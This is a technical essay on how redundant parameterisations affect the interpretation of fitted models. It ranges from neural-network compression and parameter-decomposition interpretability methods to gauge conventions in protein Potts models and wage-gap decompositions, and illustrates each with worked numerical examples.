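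Rewriting the model first can prevent this loss, and Kim gives three examples. Weight equalisation, from Nagel and colleagues (2019), rescales the weights of ReLU-like units so that neighbouring layers have similar weight ranges, without changing the model's output. If a unit's incoming weights reach 0.1 and its outgoing weights reach 10, multiplying the incoming weights by 10 and dividing the outgoing weights by 10 makes both reach 1.

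SmoothQuant (Xiao et al., 2023) moves scale from activations into weights. Suppose one dimension of a signal reaches 100 while the weights that multiply it reach 1. Dividing the signal by 10 and multiplying the weights by 10 makes both easier to round. If a normalisation layer produces the signal, its gain can absorb the division. This dimension will then appear ten times less important than before in a ranking by gain, but ten times more important in a ranking by the size of the next matrix's columns.

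SliceGPT (Ashkboos et al., 2024) rotates a transformer's internal representation without changing the function the model computes. It then deletes rows and columns to make the matrices smaller, which does change the function. Each coordinate afterwards is generally a mixture of many old ones, so an earlier finding that dimension 300 responds to legal language would no longer describe any single coordinate in the file.

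Parameterisations that compute the same function can behave differently once their weights are quantised. The pairs (2, 3), (1.2, 5) and (0.4, 15) all compute 6x. If we round the weights to whole numbers, (2, 3) still computes 6x, but (1.2, 5) becomes (1, 5) and computes 5x, while (0.4, 15) becomes (0, 15) and outputs 0 for every input. An engineer therefore has good reason to care about the size of individual weights, even though the original function does not determine it.

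Kim warns that compression pipelines often combine such a rewriting with a pruning step that ranks components by their gradients. The ranking then reflects a scale chosen to reduce rounding errors. Kim's audits used scales chosen for testing, so they do not show how much these tools' scales would reorder the components. Comparisons between checkpoints are more clearly at risk, because the weights of a model and its equalised copy differ greatly although nothing has been learned. Grafting only a few of these differences back would damage the model.

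### What the stored numbers are evidence of

Suppose a file contains (2.16, 2.77). If plain gradient descent with small steps and no weight decay produced it, and nobody has rewritten it since, then w² − g² was 3 at the start, as it is now. The run could have begun at (1, 2) or (0, 1.73), but not at (2, 1). If an optimiser with equal steps produced it, then w − g has been about 0.61 throughout, which rules out (1, 2) too. The possible starting points therefore depend on the training rule, and after a long run with weight decay the final values reveal almost nothing about where the run began. A log of the run is much better evidence than the final values. The difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version is better evidence than the final values but worse than a log, because it shows which parameters moved but not in what order or by what path.

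This history is not evidence about the function, which depends only on the product, 6. If an engineer equalises the model before releasing it, the file contains (2.45, 2.45), as it would for any other positive pair that computes 6x. The two numbers are then equal because of the equalisation rule, so their equality is not evidence of the training history or the function.

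## Interpretability methods that explain a model through its weights

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the algorithm that a trained network has learned, and several of their methods start from its weights. These methods usually combine the weights into larger objects and interpret those, rather than interpreting each weight separately. The credit they give therefore depends on the parameterisation only if those objects change when the same function is written with different weights.

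### Reading circuits from products of weights

Circuit analysis traces how information passes from one component of a model to the next. Since Elhage and colleagues (2021), its practitioners have described an attention head by two products of its weight matrices, query with key and value with output. These products stay the same when the head's internal dimensions are mixed in a way that leaves its behaviour unchanged.

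*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 study in the Transformer Circuits series, carries the multiplication further for a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and no normalisation layers. The researchers first fitted a transcoder, a wider substitute for the feed-forward layer that imitates its outputs while using only a few of its own units, called features, at a time. They then multiplied matrices together until every remaining weight connected tokens, positions, features or output words, all of which a person can inspect. There are about 331 million of these products, which they call virtual weights.

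Virtual weights are the products of the weights that write to the residual stream and the weights that read from it, so they describe the model without the stream itself. In a model without normalisation, any invertible matrix can re-express the stream if the weights that write to it and read from it are adjusted to compensate. The matrix then cancels in every product, so virtual weights depend much less on the parameterisation than stored weights do.

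Many of the large virtual weights are meaningless. When the model completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE, it has to predict "E" after the token "IN", but the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The researchers call this an interference weight and attribute it to the model having to fit a very large number of connections through a residual stream of only 256 dimensions.

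To find such weights, they estimated how far removing each one would shift the output probabilities (its effectiveness) and, for some of them, how much removing it would raise the loss (its helpfulness). The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from the same token. Deleting the least effective 70 per cent of all virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and deleting 85 per cent raised it by 0.1 nats.

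Large weights are sometimes informative. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights on the bytes that begin Chinese characters, which helped in interpreting the feature. But a feature that responds to line breaks had its largest positive weights from positions in the text, and a second path through the attention layer offset them almost completely, leaving a roughly constant contribution. A weight can therefore have the same value in every gauge of the residual stream and still explain nothing about what the model does.

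Virtual weights can also change while the model's predictions stay the same. If the transcoder's features use ReLU, doubling a feature's activity and halving its outgoing weights changes every virtual weight into or out of it. A token's weights to the output can also all shift by the same number, because adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose there are only two output words, and a token adds 2 to the logit of the first and 0 to the second. Adding 0 to the first and −2 to the second gives the same probabilities. Removing the token's weight to the first word changes the prediction only in the first version, so even ablation depends on the parameterisation here. Subtracting each token's average weight over the vocabulary would remove this ambiguity by convention.

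### The search for an invariant basis

In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) argued that parameters and activations give an obscured view of a network's computation because many parameter settings implement the same function. Paired products deal with one known case of this redundancy, but Bushnaq and colleagues expected trained networks to contain others. For example, a layer's activations may be linearly dependent across the data, or several ReLU units may switch on for the same inputs.

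They proposed an effective parameter count, equal to twice the local learning coefficient of a loss that compares a parameter setting's outputs with the original model's. For y = g·w·x at (g, w) = (2, 3), the coefficient is ½ and the count is 1, as it should be because only the product g·w affects the output. They conjectured that a fully invariant description of a network would need exactly this many parameters. But the count depends on how much error is tolerated. A loss of 0.01w² + w⁴ behaves like w² when the loss is far below about 0.0002 and like w⁴ when it is far above, so the count falls from 1 to ½ as the tolerance rises.

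In a sequel, *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a working method. They went backwards from a network's output, choosing new axes for each layer's activations. They whitened the activations and dropped directions that hardly vary. They then measured how strongly each remaining direction affects the next layer, rotated the axes to the singular vectors of that effect, and scaled each axis by the strength of its effect.

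The algebra suggests that this basis barely depends on the coordinates chosen for a layer's activations. Whitening undoes any invertible linear change of the activations except a rotation, and the singular vectors then fix the rotation, apart from their signs and any ties between singular values. Only the cut-offs for dropping directions still depend on scale. Whitening alone, as Cain proposes, inflates directions that carry mostly noise, and the final scaling corrects this.

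In an image classifier and a transformer trained on modular addition, the new basis isolated the relevant features better than principal components did. In GPT-2 Small and a language model with about a million parameters, the interactions stayed dense and the features were no easier to interpret. Removing the gauge was therefore not enough to make a language model interpretable. Bushnaq and colleagues had assumed that a layer has no more features than dimensions. If it has more, a condition called superposition, no choice of basis can give each feature its own axis.

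### From whole components to rank-one pieces

Several of the same researchers then turned from activations to the parameters themselves. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all of a network's weights as one long vector θ and look for components that add up to it:

θ ≈ P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Each component is as long as θ and can span several layers. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, trains the components with three losses:

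- Faithfulness is the squared error between θ and the sum of the components.
- Minimality uses gradients to estimate each component's influence on an input, keeps only the k most influential components, and compares the resulting output with the original.
- Simplicity raises the singular values of each active component's matrices to a power p between 0 and 1 and adds them up, as a trainable substitute for rank.

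Braun and colleagues tested the method on three small networks whose mechanisms they knew. The first stores more input features than it has hidden dimensions, the second computes more functions than it has neurons, and the third spreads functions like these over several layers. The method recovered the known mechanisms with a small error.

It was too expensive for larger models, because each component takes as much memory as the network. It also required a good guess for k. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, instead split each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents:

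W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

A subcomponent measures its input along the direction v_c and writes the result along u_c. For each input, a small trained network predicts the subcomponent's causal importance, a number from 0 to 1 for how much of the subcomponent must stay on. Training multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its causal importance and 1, and penalises any change in the output. Another penalty pushes the causal importances towards 0. The method keeps its predecessor's squared error on the weights but drops the penalty on singular values. It solved the three original test networks and two harder ones on which its predecessor had struggled.

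*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) extended this method to transformers. The first model it decomposed has two attention layers with one head each, and learns to find an earlier copy of a marker token and output the token that followed it. Each query, key and value matrix needed only one subcomponent, except the second layer's value matrix. That matrix needed 11, probably because it has to transmit which of 128 tokens the model should copy.

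They also decomposed GPT-2 Small on two sentences, saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and Tiger Woods plays golf. Only 96 subcomponents were active. Suppressing one or two directions in the first feed-forward layer made the correct sport much less likely, with little effect on unrelated examples. After the edit for Tiger Woods, the model could still name him as the most famous athlete in golf.

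### A whole language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed all of a language model except its embeddings. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. Their version of the method adds two losses. One penalises changes in the output when an adversary, rather than random sampling, chooses the multipliers to do the most damage; random multipliers are still used as well. The other is a second sparsity penalty, which discourages subcomponents that are needed for many different inputs. Each weight matrix now exactly equals the sum of its subcomponents and a remainder matrix, which is kept small by the earlier method's squared error on the weights.

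The 24 decomposed matrices yielded 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were in use. On average, the model needed 205 of them at each token, or 2.1 per cent. The model's validation loss depended on which ones stayed on:

| What stays on | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 |
| Random partial removal of unimportant ones | 2.84 |
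| Only those predicted to matter, under four rules | 2.94 to 3.02 |

A loss between 2.94 and 3.02 corresponds to the original model after 8 to 12 per cent of its training. The adversary, which searched for the worst removals, did more harm. The KL divergence, a measure of how far the output probabilities had moved, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 25.3 after 160. Removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore changes the model's output a great deal.

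The decomposition also writes each head's query–key product, and so each attention score, as a sum over pairs of subcomponents, one from the query matrix and one from the key matrix. One pair accounts for much of the attention that several heads in the second layer give to recent tokens. Analysing the model head by head would have divided this behaviour among those heads.

### What a rewriting does to the components

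Braun and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that different parameters can produce the same behaviour. For this reason, they call their own requirement, that the components add up to the actual network's parameters, stricter. Their method explains one particular set of parameters, and a different set that produces the same behaviour would have different components. The answers below on whether the two sets of components correspond come from algebra and worked examples, not from experiments on trained models.

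Let T be a matrix that rescales, reorders or mixes the parameters and preserves the function at every parameter setting. If θ is the sum of the components P_c, then Tθ is the sum of the components TP_c. Since T also preserves the functions of partly ablated models,

f(x, Σ m_c TP_c) = f(x, Σ m_c P_c)

for every choice of multipliers m_c. Removing a component, wholly or in part, therefore has the same effect in both versions.

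Gradient-times-component credits survive as well, because the gradient is multiplied by the transposed inverse of T, which cancels the T in front of P_c. For example, split the setting (g, w) = (2, 3) into (2, 1) and (0, 2). At x = 1 the gradient is (3, 2), so the credits are 8 and 4. After a rewriting to (6, 1), the components are (6, ⅓) and (0, ⅔), the gradient is (1, 6), and the credits are again 8 and 4. (They add up to twice the output because the model multiplies two parameters.)

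In this respect a component is unlike a numbered coordinate of a low-rank adapter, because it moves with the rewriting.

This correspondence does not guarantee that a method applied to the rewritten model would find the components TP_c, because its objective may prefer others. Rescaling and mixing preserve rank but not singular values, so the simplicity loss of the attribution-based method can change its preference. Let a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) feed two ReLU units, and let p = ½. Here are two ways to split it:

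- One piece for each unit, with rows (2, 1) and (0, 0), and rows (0, 0) and (1, 2). Both singular values are √5, and the penalty is 2.99.
- One piece for each singular direction, with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5), and rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). The singular values are 3 and 1, and the penalty is 2.73.

The second split has the lower penalty. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes the penalties to 6.22 and 7.28, so the first split then has the lower penalty. The order reverses for any factor above 3. If both splits reproduce the outputs equally well, and the outgoing weights add the same penalty under either split, the method would select different explanations for the original and rescaled networks, even though they compute the same function.

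The first network that Braun and colleagues tested could not have exposed this problem. Its output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), which depends on W only through WᵀW. Only rotations of W preserve that product, and they leave W's singular values unchanged.

Rank-one subcomponents avoid most of the difficulty. A linear rewriting turns a rank-one matrix into another rank-one matrix, so the constraint still holds. The losses that compare outputs and the penalties on causal importance also keep their values when the subcomponents are rewritten along with the weights. In the stochastic method and its language-model version, the squared error on the weights is the only explicit loss term that the rewriting can change.

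| Term in the objective | After a rotation | After rescaling or other mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Output error after removing components | same | same |
| Causal importance penalties | same | same |
| Rank | same | same |
| Penalty on singular values | same | changes |
| Squared error on the weights | same | changes unless the error is zero |

If a rewriting multiplies a matrix by 10, an error in that matrix counts 100 times as much. In the language model, dropping the remainder raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.72, so the remainder was small but not zero. Parameterisation can also affect the decomposition less directly. Uneven rescaling can distort the normalised activations given to the network that predicts causal importance, and gradient training can reach different solutions from equivalent parameterisations even if the objective is the same. A direct test would decompose a model and a rescaled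 copy, apply the same rescaling to the first set of subcomponents, and compare the result with the second set.

### How the data choose between splits

Objectives based on ablation also pick one split over another, which invariance alone cannot do. The earlier matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) can be split into one piece for each input coordinate, or into a skewed pair in which one piece has rows (3, −4) and (0, 0) and the other has rows (0, 4) and (0, 1). If each input uses only one coordinate, the first split needs only one piece for each input. The skewed split needs both pieces for the input (0, 1), because the −4 in one has to cancel the 4 in the other. The penalty on causal importance therefore favours the first split.

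If every input uses both coordinates, each split needs two pieces on every input, so the penalty does not favour any one split. Only the sum of the pieces is well determined. Grouping subcomponents that are always active together, as in one step of the language-model study, would recover that sum. A label on a single subcomponent in such a group is no better justified than a label on one coordinate of a low-rank product.

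Exact rewritings that are not linear in the weights cause another difficulty. GPT-2, for example, allows the shift described earlier, which moves a constant from a value bias into the output bias. The change to the output bias compensates for the shift only if the output matrix is whole. When someone removes a subcomponent of that matrix, the compensation is no longer correct, and the result of the ablation depends on the constant. Removing a subcomponent sets its contribution to zero, and in a model with these biases the gauge determines which activation counts as zero. The ablation therefore has an implicit activation baseline, although Bushnaq and colleagues write that working on parameters avoids having to choose one.

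The method of suppressing a subcomponent matters too. Christensen and Smith scale its two directions to unit length and remove the weight matrix's projection onto them, rather than subtracting the subcomponent from the weights. Suppose the weights into one unit are (3, 1) and the subcomponent is (1, 1). The projection is (2, 2), and removing it leaves (1, −1). Halving the gain on the first input and doubling the first weight to compensate changes the weights to (6, 1) and the subcomponent to (2, 1). Removing the projection then leaves (0.8, −1.6), which, with the halved gain, is equivalent to (0.4, −1.6) in the original version, so the same edit has produced a different function. Subtracting the subcomponent would have left the equivalent of (2, 0) in both versions.

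Even the size of a subcomponent's activity depends on a convention, since doubling v_c and halving u_c doubles the activity but leaves the subcomponent unchanged. In the language-model study, Bushnaq and colleagues multiply the activity by the length of u_c, which removes this ambiguity but not the ambiguity in how the model itself is parameterised. They also compare how much of a subcomponent's weight lies in each attention head. Multiplying a head's query matrix by a number and dividing its key matrix by the same number changes these amounts, although it cannot make a zero amount nonzero. They treat the comparison as weak evidence and follow it with ablations, which do not have this problem.

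### Credit in a stated normalisation

Muriithi and colleagues keep individual parameters as their units and state the normalisation in which they compute credit. As described earlier, they weigh each parameter's change by its effect on the output, so rescaling does not alter the credits. In symbols, they minimise

Σ Sᵢ²cᵢ²

where cᵢ is the change in parameter i, and Sᵢ, its functional sensitivity, is the root-mean-square derivative of the output with respect to it over a set of test inputs. Mixing parameters changes the separate terms, and the credits with them. (The formula they print for the solution multiplies the matrix of derivatives by the sensitivities where minimising this sum requires dividing by them, apparently a misprint.) They also discard directions whose singular value is below a thousandth of the largest. If one applies this cut-off before normalising, rescaling can affect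 which directions remain.

In one experiment, Muriithi and colleagues used a network trained to separate an inner disc from an outer ring. Moving its parameters in the credited direction rotated the learned boundary as predicted, as long as the researchers recomputed the direction at every step. When they computed it once and kept it fixed, the network drifted away from the predicted rotation. The credits therefore describe how the function responds to small changes around one parameter setting, and they can be out of date after a larger move.

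### Judging components by what they predict

Defenders of parameter decomposition can answer that they do not need a unique decomposition. An engineer who wants to edit a model needs components that predict what an edit will do, and those predictions carry over to every linearly rewritten copy. Bushnaq and colleagues take a similarly practical view of robustness. They think a decomposition should withstand the ablations people will realistically perform on the inputs they care about, but need not withstand every combination of ablations an adversary can find.

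Some evidence suggests that the model constrains the decomposition more than the freedom to split matrices would imply. When the decomposition was repeated with half to four times the original number of available subcomponents, 6,500 to 7,000 were in use each time. These were counted slightly differently from the earlier figure of 9,972. With transcoders, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the number available. The stable count shows that the method was not simply using as many subcomponents as it was given, though it does not prove that each run found the same ones.

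The editing experiment by Bushnaq and colleagues offers more modest support. They chose a subcomponent that is active at the start of text emoticons and redirected its output so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. The edit worked, but a low-rank adapter trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects for the same change in behaviour. An adapter trained on 10 examples disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed text elsewhere more. They call the example cherry-picked because they selected a behaviour for which the model seemed to have dedicated subcomponents.

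A successful edit is also weaker evidence about where a model stores something than it may appear. Christensen and Smith suggest that their edits may have found where GPT-2 Small stores each athlete's sport, but they cite earlier work in which researchers changed a fact by editing a layer that did not store it. An edit shows that changing those weights changes the answer, which anyone can check by making the corresponding change in any copy of the model. Showing that the fact is stored there also requires ruling out other decompositions that predict the same edits equally well.

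## Evidence from fitted models in biology and economics

Biologists and economists also interpret fitted parameters that their data do not fully determine. Their models are much simpler than neural networks, so one can count the redundancy exactly. Biologists can compare some of their conclusions with measured protein structures.

### Fields and couplings in protein families

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Biologists line up related proteins from many species in a table, with one row for each protein and one column for each site in the chain. Each entry is one of 21 letters, which stand for the 20 amino acids and a gap. If two sites touch in the folded protein, a change at one can make up for a harmful change at the other, so the letters in their columns tend to vary together. Two sites that do not touch can also vary together if both touch a third.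 To separate direct links from indirect ones, researchers fit a Potts model, which gives each sequence the probability

P(a₁, …, a_N) = (1/Z)·exp[Σᵢ hᵢ(aᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ)]

The field hᵢ(a) measures the preference for letter a at site i. The coupling Jᵢⱼ(a, b) measures the preference for a at site i together with b at site j. Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

Fields and couplings can exchange value without changing any probability. Rizzato, Coucke and colleagues (2019), in *Inference of compressed Potts graphical models*, write the general transformation as

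hᵢ(a) → hᵢ(a) + Hᵢ + Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ(a)

Jᵢⱼ(a, b) → Jᵢⱼ(a, b) − Kᵢⱼ(a) − Kⱼᵢ(b) + κᵢⱼ

where each Kᵢⱼ is any function of a letter, and Hᵢ and κᵢⱼ are constants. The K terms cancel in the exponent, and Z absorbs the constants.

A model of two sites, each with 21 possible letters, has 2 × 21 fields and 21² couplings, or 483 parameters. The two sites can form 441 sequences, whose probabilities add up to one, so 440 numbers are enough to describe the distribution and 43 parameters are redundant. For a protein with 100 sites, the model has about 2.19 million parameters, of which 1.98 million are independent.

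The smallest case has two sites and two letters, A and B. Suppose the only nonzero parameter is J(A, A) = 1. The sequence AA then has a probability of 0.475, and the other three have 0.175 each. Every row of this table gives these probabilities:

| Convention | J(A, A) | J(A, B) and J(B, A) | J(B, B) | Field of A | Field of B | Norm of J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B as reference letter | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
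| A as reference letter | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Zero-sum | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| Smallest sum of squares | 0.42 | −0.25 | 0.08 | 0.17 | −0.17 | 0.55 |

The fields are the same at both sites, and the norm is the square root of the sum of the four squared couplings. A reference letter is one whose fields and couplings are all zero. The zero-sum convention makes the fields at each site, and every row and column of couplings, add up to zero. (Here it also leaves a constant of 0.25 in the exponent, which Z absorbs.)

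In the first row the interaction seems to be between two As, and in the second between two Bs. The data cannot settle which is right. They do determine the combination

J(A, A) − J(A, B) − J(B, A) + J(B, B)

which is 1 in every row. It equals the logarithm of P(AA)·P(BB)/(P(AB)·P(BA)), so one can compute it from the probabilities alone.

### Why contact scores use the zero-sum convention

To predict which sites touch, biologists reduce each pair's coupling matrix to one number, usually its norm. Reparameterising the model can make this number arbitrarily large without changing the model's predictions. In the first row of the table, adding 10 to J(A, A) and J(A, B) and subtracting 10 from the field of A at the first site raises the norm from 1 to almost 15. The same change gives a large norm to a pair of sites that do not interact at all. Ranking pairs by raw norm is therefore as arbitrary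 as ranking attention heads by raw gradient.

*Fast pseudolikelihood maximization for direct-coupling analysis of protein structure* (Ekeberg, Hartonen and Aurell, 2014) uses the zero-sum convention because a contact score should leave out anything that the fields could explain. Preferences at a single site are weak evidence of whether two sites touch. The zero-sum convention moves as much as possible into the fields, which minimises the norm of the couplings. The conversion subtracts each row's average and each column's average from the couplings and adds back the overall average. In the example, 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.25. Every equivalent set of parameters gives the same result, so the zero-sum norm is an observable, unlike the norm of the stored couplings.

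Ekeberg and colleagues make another correction to get the final score. They subtract from each pair's norm the product of the two sites' average norms divided by the average norm over all pairs. They report that this score performed significantly better than the norm alone, and that nobody knew why. It also outperformed an earlier score called direct information, which is gauge-invariant too because it refits the fields for each pair. So although invariance rules out many bad scores, it was not enough to identify the best one here.

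### How regularisation chooses a convention

A Potts model has so many parameters that researchers add a penalty on the squares of the fields and couplings. Equivalent parameter settings fit the data equally well, so the penalty determines which one is chosen. If fields and couplings have equal weight, the penalty is smallest for the setting in the last row of the table, where the squares add up to 0.42, compared with 0.5 for the zero-sum row and 1 for the first. Ekeberg and colleagues derive the condition that this setting meets, which is that the couplings in each row of the coupling matrix add up to the field of the matching letter (here, 0.42 − 0.25 = 0.17).

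The convention selected depends on the penalty strengths. For a model with 50 sites, Rizzato and colleagues penalise fields 500 times more weakly than couplings, a ratio that would bring the example very close to the zero-sum row. Someone who compared the raw couplings from two programs could therefore mistake a difference in penalties for a difference in biology. Weight decay similarly favours balanced pairs of factors in a neural network.

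Posfai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships* that a penalty on the parameters both selects a gauge and changes the model's predictions, whereas gauge fixing changes only the parameters. They also prove that the gauge and the penalty on the predictions can be chosen separately, because for any linear gauge and any suitable penalty on the predictions, some penalty on the parameters produces both.

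### What known protein structures test

Ekeberg and colleagues compared their predictions with 148 structures measured by X-ray crystallography. They counted two sites as touching if they were within 8.5 ångströms of each other and more than four positions apart in the chain. In many families, almost all of the hundred highest-scoring pairs touched, but in a few only 10 to 30 per cent did. Results could also differ within a family. For the Kringle domain, which occurs in several blood proteins, almost 80 per cent of the top hundred pairs were correct for one human protein but only about 20 per cent for another.

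These tests justify using the corrected zero-sum norm to predict contacts in most families, but not reading a single coupling as the strength of a bond. The norm squares the couplings, so reversing all their signs would give the same score. A correct contact prediction therefore cannot show whether two amino acids favour or avoid each other, or how strongly.

The tests do not compare conventions either. Muntoni, Pagnani and colleagues (2021), in *adabmDCA*, tested three fitting methods on one small protein domain and found them about equally accurate. They converted all the couplings to the zero-sum convention before scoring them, which made the comparison between methods fair.

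Gauge fixing does not solve the problem of scarce data. Alignments usually contain thousands or tens of thousands of sequences, far fewer than the 1.98 million independent parameters of a protein with 100 sites. So although the zero-sum gauge gives each coupling a unique value, many of these values depend more on the penalty than on the proteins. Posfai and colleagues distinguish gauge freedoms from such "sloppy" directions, where changing the parameters affects the predictions but the data barely constrain the change.

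### Unique values or intrinsic effects

Posfai, McCandlish and Kinney (2025) argue in *Symmetry, gauge freedoms, and the interpretability of sequence-function relationships* that writing the model without redundant parameters, though an obvious remedy, gives up another kind of interpretability.

Suppose a protein's activity is 5, 3 or 1 depending on whether one site holds A, B or C. With C as the reference, the model needs only three parameters, whose values are unique: a constant of 1, an effect of 4 for A and an effect of 2 for B. Swapping the names of A and C changes the constant to 5, the effect of A to −4 and the effect of B to −2. The activity with B is still 3, but B's parameter has changed sign because it is the difference in activity between B and whichever letter is called C.

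A model with a constant and an effect for each of the three letters avoids this. If the two letters other than B exchange names, their effects also trade places and B's stays the same, so each parameter belongs to its own letter. But one can add any number to all three effects and subtract it from the constant without changing the model's predictions, which is called a gauge freedom. Posfai, McCandlish and Kinney prove that a model combining at least two sets of parameters, here the constant and the letter effects, has gauge freedoms if its parameters follow their letters when the letters exchange names. They conjecture that every nontrivial model whose parameters describe the intrinsic effects of letters also has gauge freedoms.

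Their remedy is to keep the redundancy and state a gauge. In an example from the software paper *GaugeFixer*, a site with two letters has an activity of 0 for A and 2 for B. Under the zero-sum convention, the constant is 1, which is the average activity, and the effects are −1 for A and 1 for B, which are the departures from that average.

The appropriate gauge depends on the question. Posfai, Zhou and colleagues analysed measurements of how strongly nearly all 160,000 variants of the protein GB1, which differ at four sites, bind to an antibody. Their model has 2,481 parameters, 238 of them redundant. In the zero-sum gauge, the average variant scores −4.68 on a logarithmic scale and the natural protein scores −0.21. Effects of single sites account for 2.32 of the difference of 4.47, and interactions between sites account for the other 2.15. Interactions therefore supply almost half of the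 natural protein's advantage over the average variant. If the natural protein is the reference instead, its own effects and interactions are all zero, so they cannot be used to calculate such a share.

To compare gauges, they also wrote the same model in four of them, one for all variants and three for smaller regions of similar high-activity variants, and then deleted every interaction. The four simplified models make different predictions, and each was the most accurate for the variants it was designed for. Accuracy here means agreement with the full model, not with new measurements. Even so, this is a practical reason to prefer a particular gauge for a particular purpose.

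### Dividing a wage gap

*From principal component to direct coupling analysis of coevolution in proteins* (Cocco, Monasson and Weigt, 2012) describes a fast fitting method that drops one letter, the reference letter, at each site. This loses no information because the letters' frequencies add up to one. Economists omit a category from a regression for the same reason.

The Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder published separately in 1973, divides the gap between two groups' average wages. It fits one wage equation to each group, with a constant c and a coefficient b for each variable x. For men (M) and women (F), the gap is

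Σ(x̄_M − x̄_F)·b_M + (c_M − c_F) + Σx̄_F·(b_M − b_F)

where x̄ is a group's average. The first sum is the part explained by differences in characteristics, such as schooling. The rest is the unexplained part, which comes from differences between the equations. A detailed decomposition goes further and credits each variable with a share of both parts.

Suppose men earn 20 an hour without a degree and 30 with one, while women earn 18 and 24. If 60 per cent of the men and half of the women have degrees, the averages are 26 and 21. Of the gap of 5, the higher share of graduates among men explains 0.1 × 10 = 1, whichever category one omits. The division of the remaining 4 does depend on the omitted category:

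| Convention | Credit to the constant | Credit to education |
|---|---|---|
| Omit "no degree" | 2 | 2 |
| Omit "degree" | 6 | −2 |
| Coefficients add up to zero | 4 | 0 |

With "no degree" omitted, the constants are 20 and 18, and the degree coefficients are 10 and 6. Education therefore gets 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2. With "degree" omitted, the constants are 30 and 24, the coefficients for having no degree are −10 and −6, and education gets −2. An analyst could truthfully report that differences in the returns to education widen the gap or that they narrow it. Oaxaca and Michael Ransom proved the general result in *Identification in Detailed Wage Decompositions* (1999) that the data do not identify the separate contribution of a categorical variable's coefficients to the unexplained part.

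Myeong-Su Yun proposed the third row's convention in *A Simple Solution to the Identification Problem in Detailed Wage Decompositions* (2005). It averages the decompositions obtained by omitting each category in turn, which is equivalent to requiring the coefficients to add up to zero. This is the zero-sum gauge again, and the result does not depend on which category is omitted.

Averaging over categories still leaves the credit dependent on how a survey defines them. Suppose the survey splits "degree" into bachelor's and master's degrees, which pay the same. The average now counts graduates twice, so the constant's credit rises to 4.67 and education's falls from 0 to −0.67, although nobody's wage has changed. Weighting the categories by their share of women would prevent this, but it would always give education a credit of zero. Continuous variables have the same problem. Moving the zero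 point of years of experience also moves credit between the constant and the coefficient, and there are no categories to average over.

Another objection is that Yun's convention can make the constant's credit harder to interpret. With "no degree" omitted, the constant's credit of 2 is the wage gap among people without degrees. Under Yun's convention, it is the gap in an imaginary population spread evenly over the categories. Nicole Fortin, Thomas Lemieux and Sergio Firpo, in *Decomposition Methods in Economics* (2011), warn that such normalisations can leave a decomposition without a simple interpretation. The gaps of 2 among people without degrees and 6 among graduates are the same under every convention, and a reader who knows both doesn't need the disputed division of credit.

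### What carries over to neural networks

The wage example resembles the comparison of two checkpoints, since it divides a difference between two fitted models among their parameters. But changing the omitted category alters the credit even when both models omit the same one, because the change mixes the coefficients with the constant, whereas applying the same rescaling to both checkpoints leaves the credit unchanged.

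Some neural-network redundancies are additive, and the biologists' methods apply to them directly. For example, subtracting the average logit removes a constant added to every logit, just as the zero-sum convention removes a constant from the fields. Posfai, Zhou and colleagues see a further use for these methods in explaining deep networks trained on biological sequences. They consider it infeasible to interpret such a network's own parameters, but many attribution methods approximate the network near one sequence with an additive model, and one then has to fix that model's gauge.

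Ekeberg and colleagues fit each site separately and obtain two estimates of every coupling matrix, in different gauges. They convert both to the zero-sum gauge and average them, and point out that averaging first would give the same result. Averaging first can fail under rescaling and mixing, which are multiplicative. In the small model, averaging the equivalent settings (2, 3) and (6, 1) gives (4, 2), which computes 8x instead of 6x, so two networks need a common gauge before their weights are averaged.

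A penalised Potts fit also has a single best solution. The likelihood has no separate peaks, as Muntoni and colleagues note, and the penalty selects one of the parameter settings that fit equally well. Two laboratories with the same data and the same penalty should therefore get the same couplings. Two training runs of a neural network, however, can end at different functions, which no choice of gauge can reconcile. There is also no complete list of rewritings for ReLU networks in general, as there is for Potts models.

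The parameters differ most in what they refer to. A coupling refers to two amino acids at two known sites, and a wage coefficient to a category that a survey defined, but a weight between two hidden units refers to nothing that anyone named before training. Biologists could test their convention because crystallography measures contacts without using the model. For a trained language model, researchers can test whether a score predicts the effects of ablation, but those effects come from the same model. The nearest equivalent of a crystal structure is a small network whose mechanism the researchers already know, like those Braun and colleagues used to test parameter decomposition.
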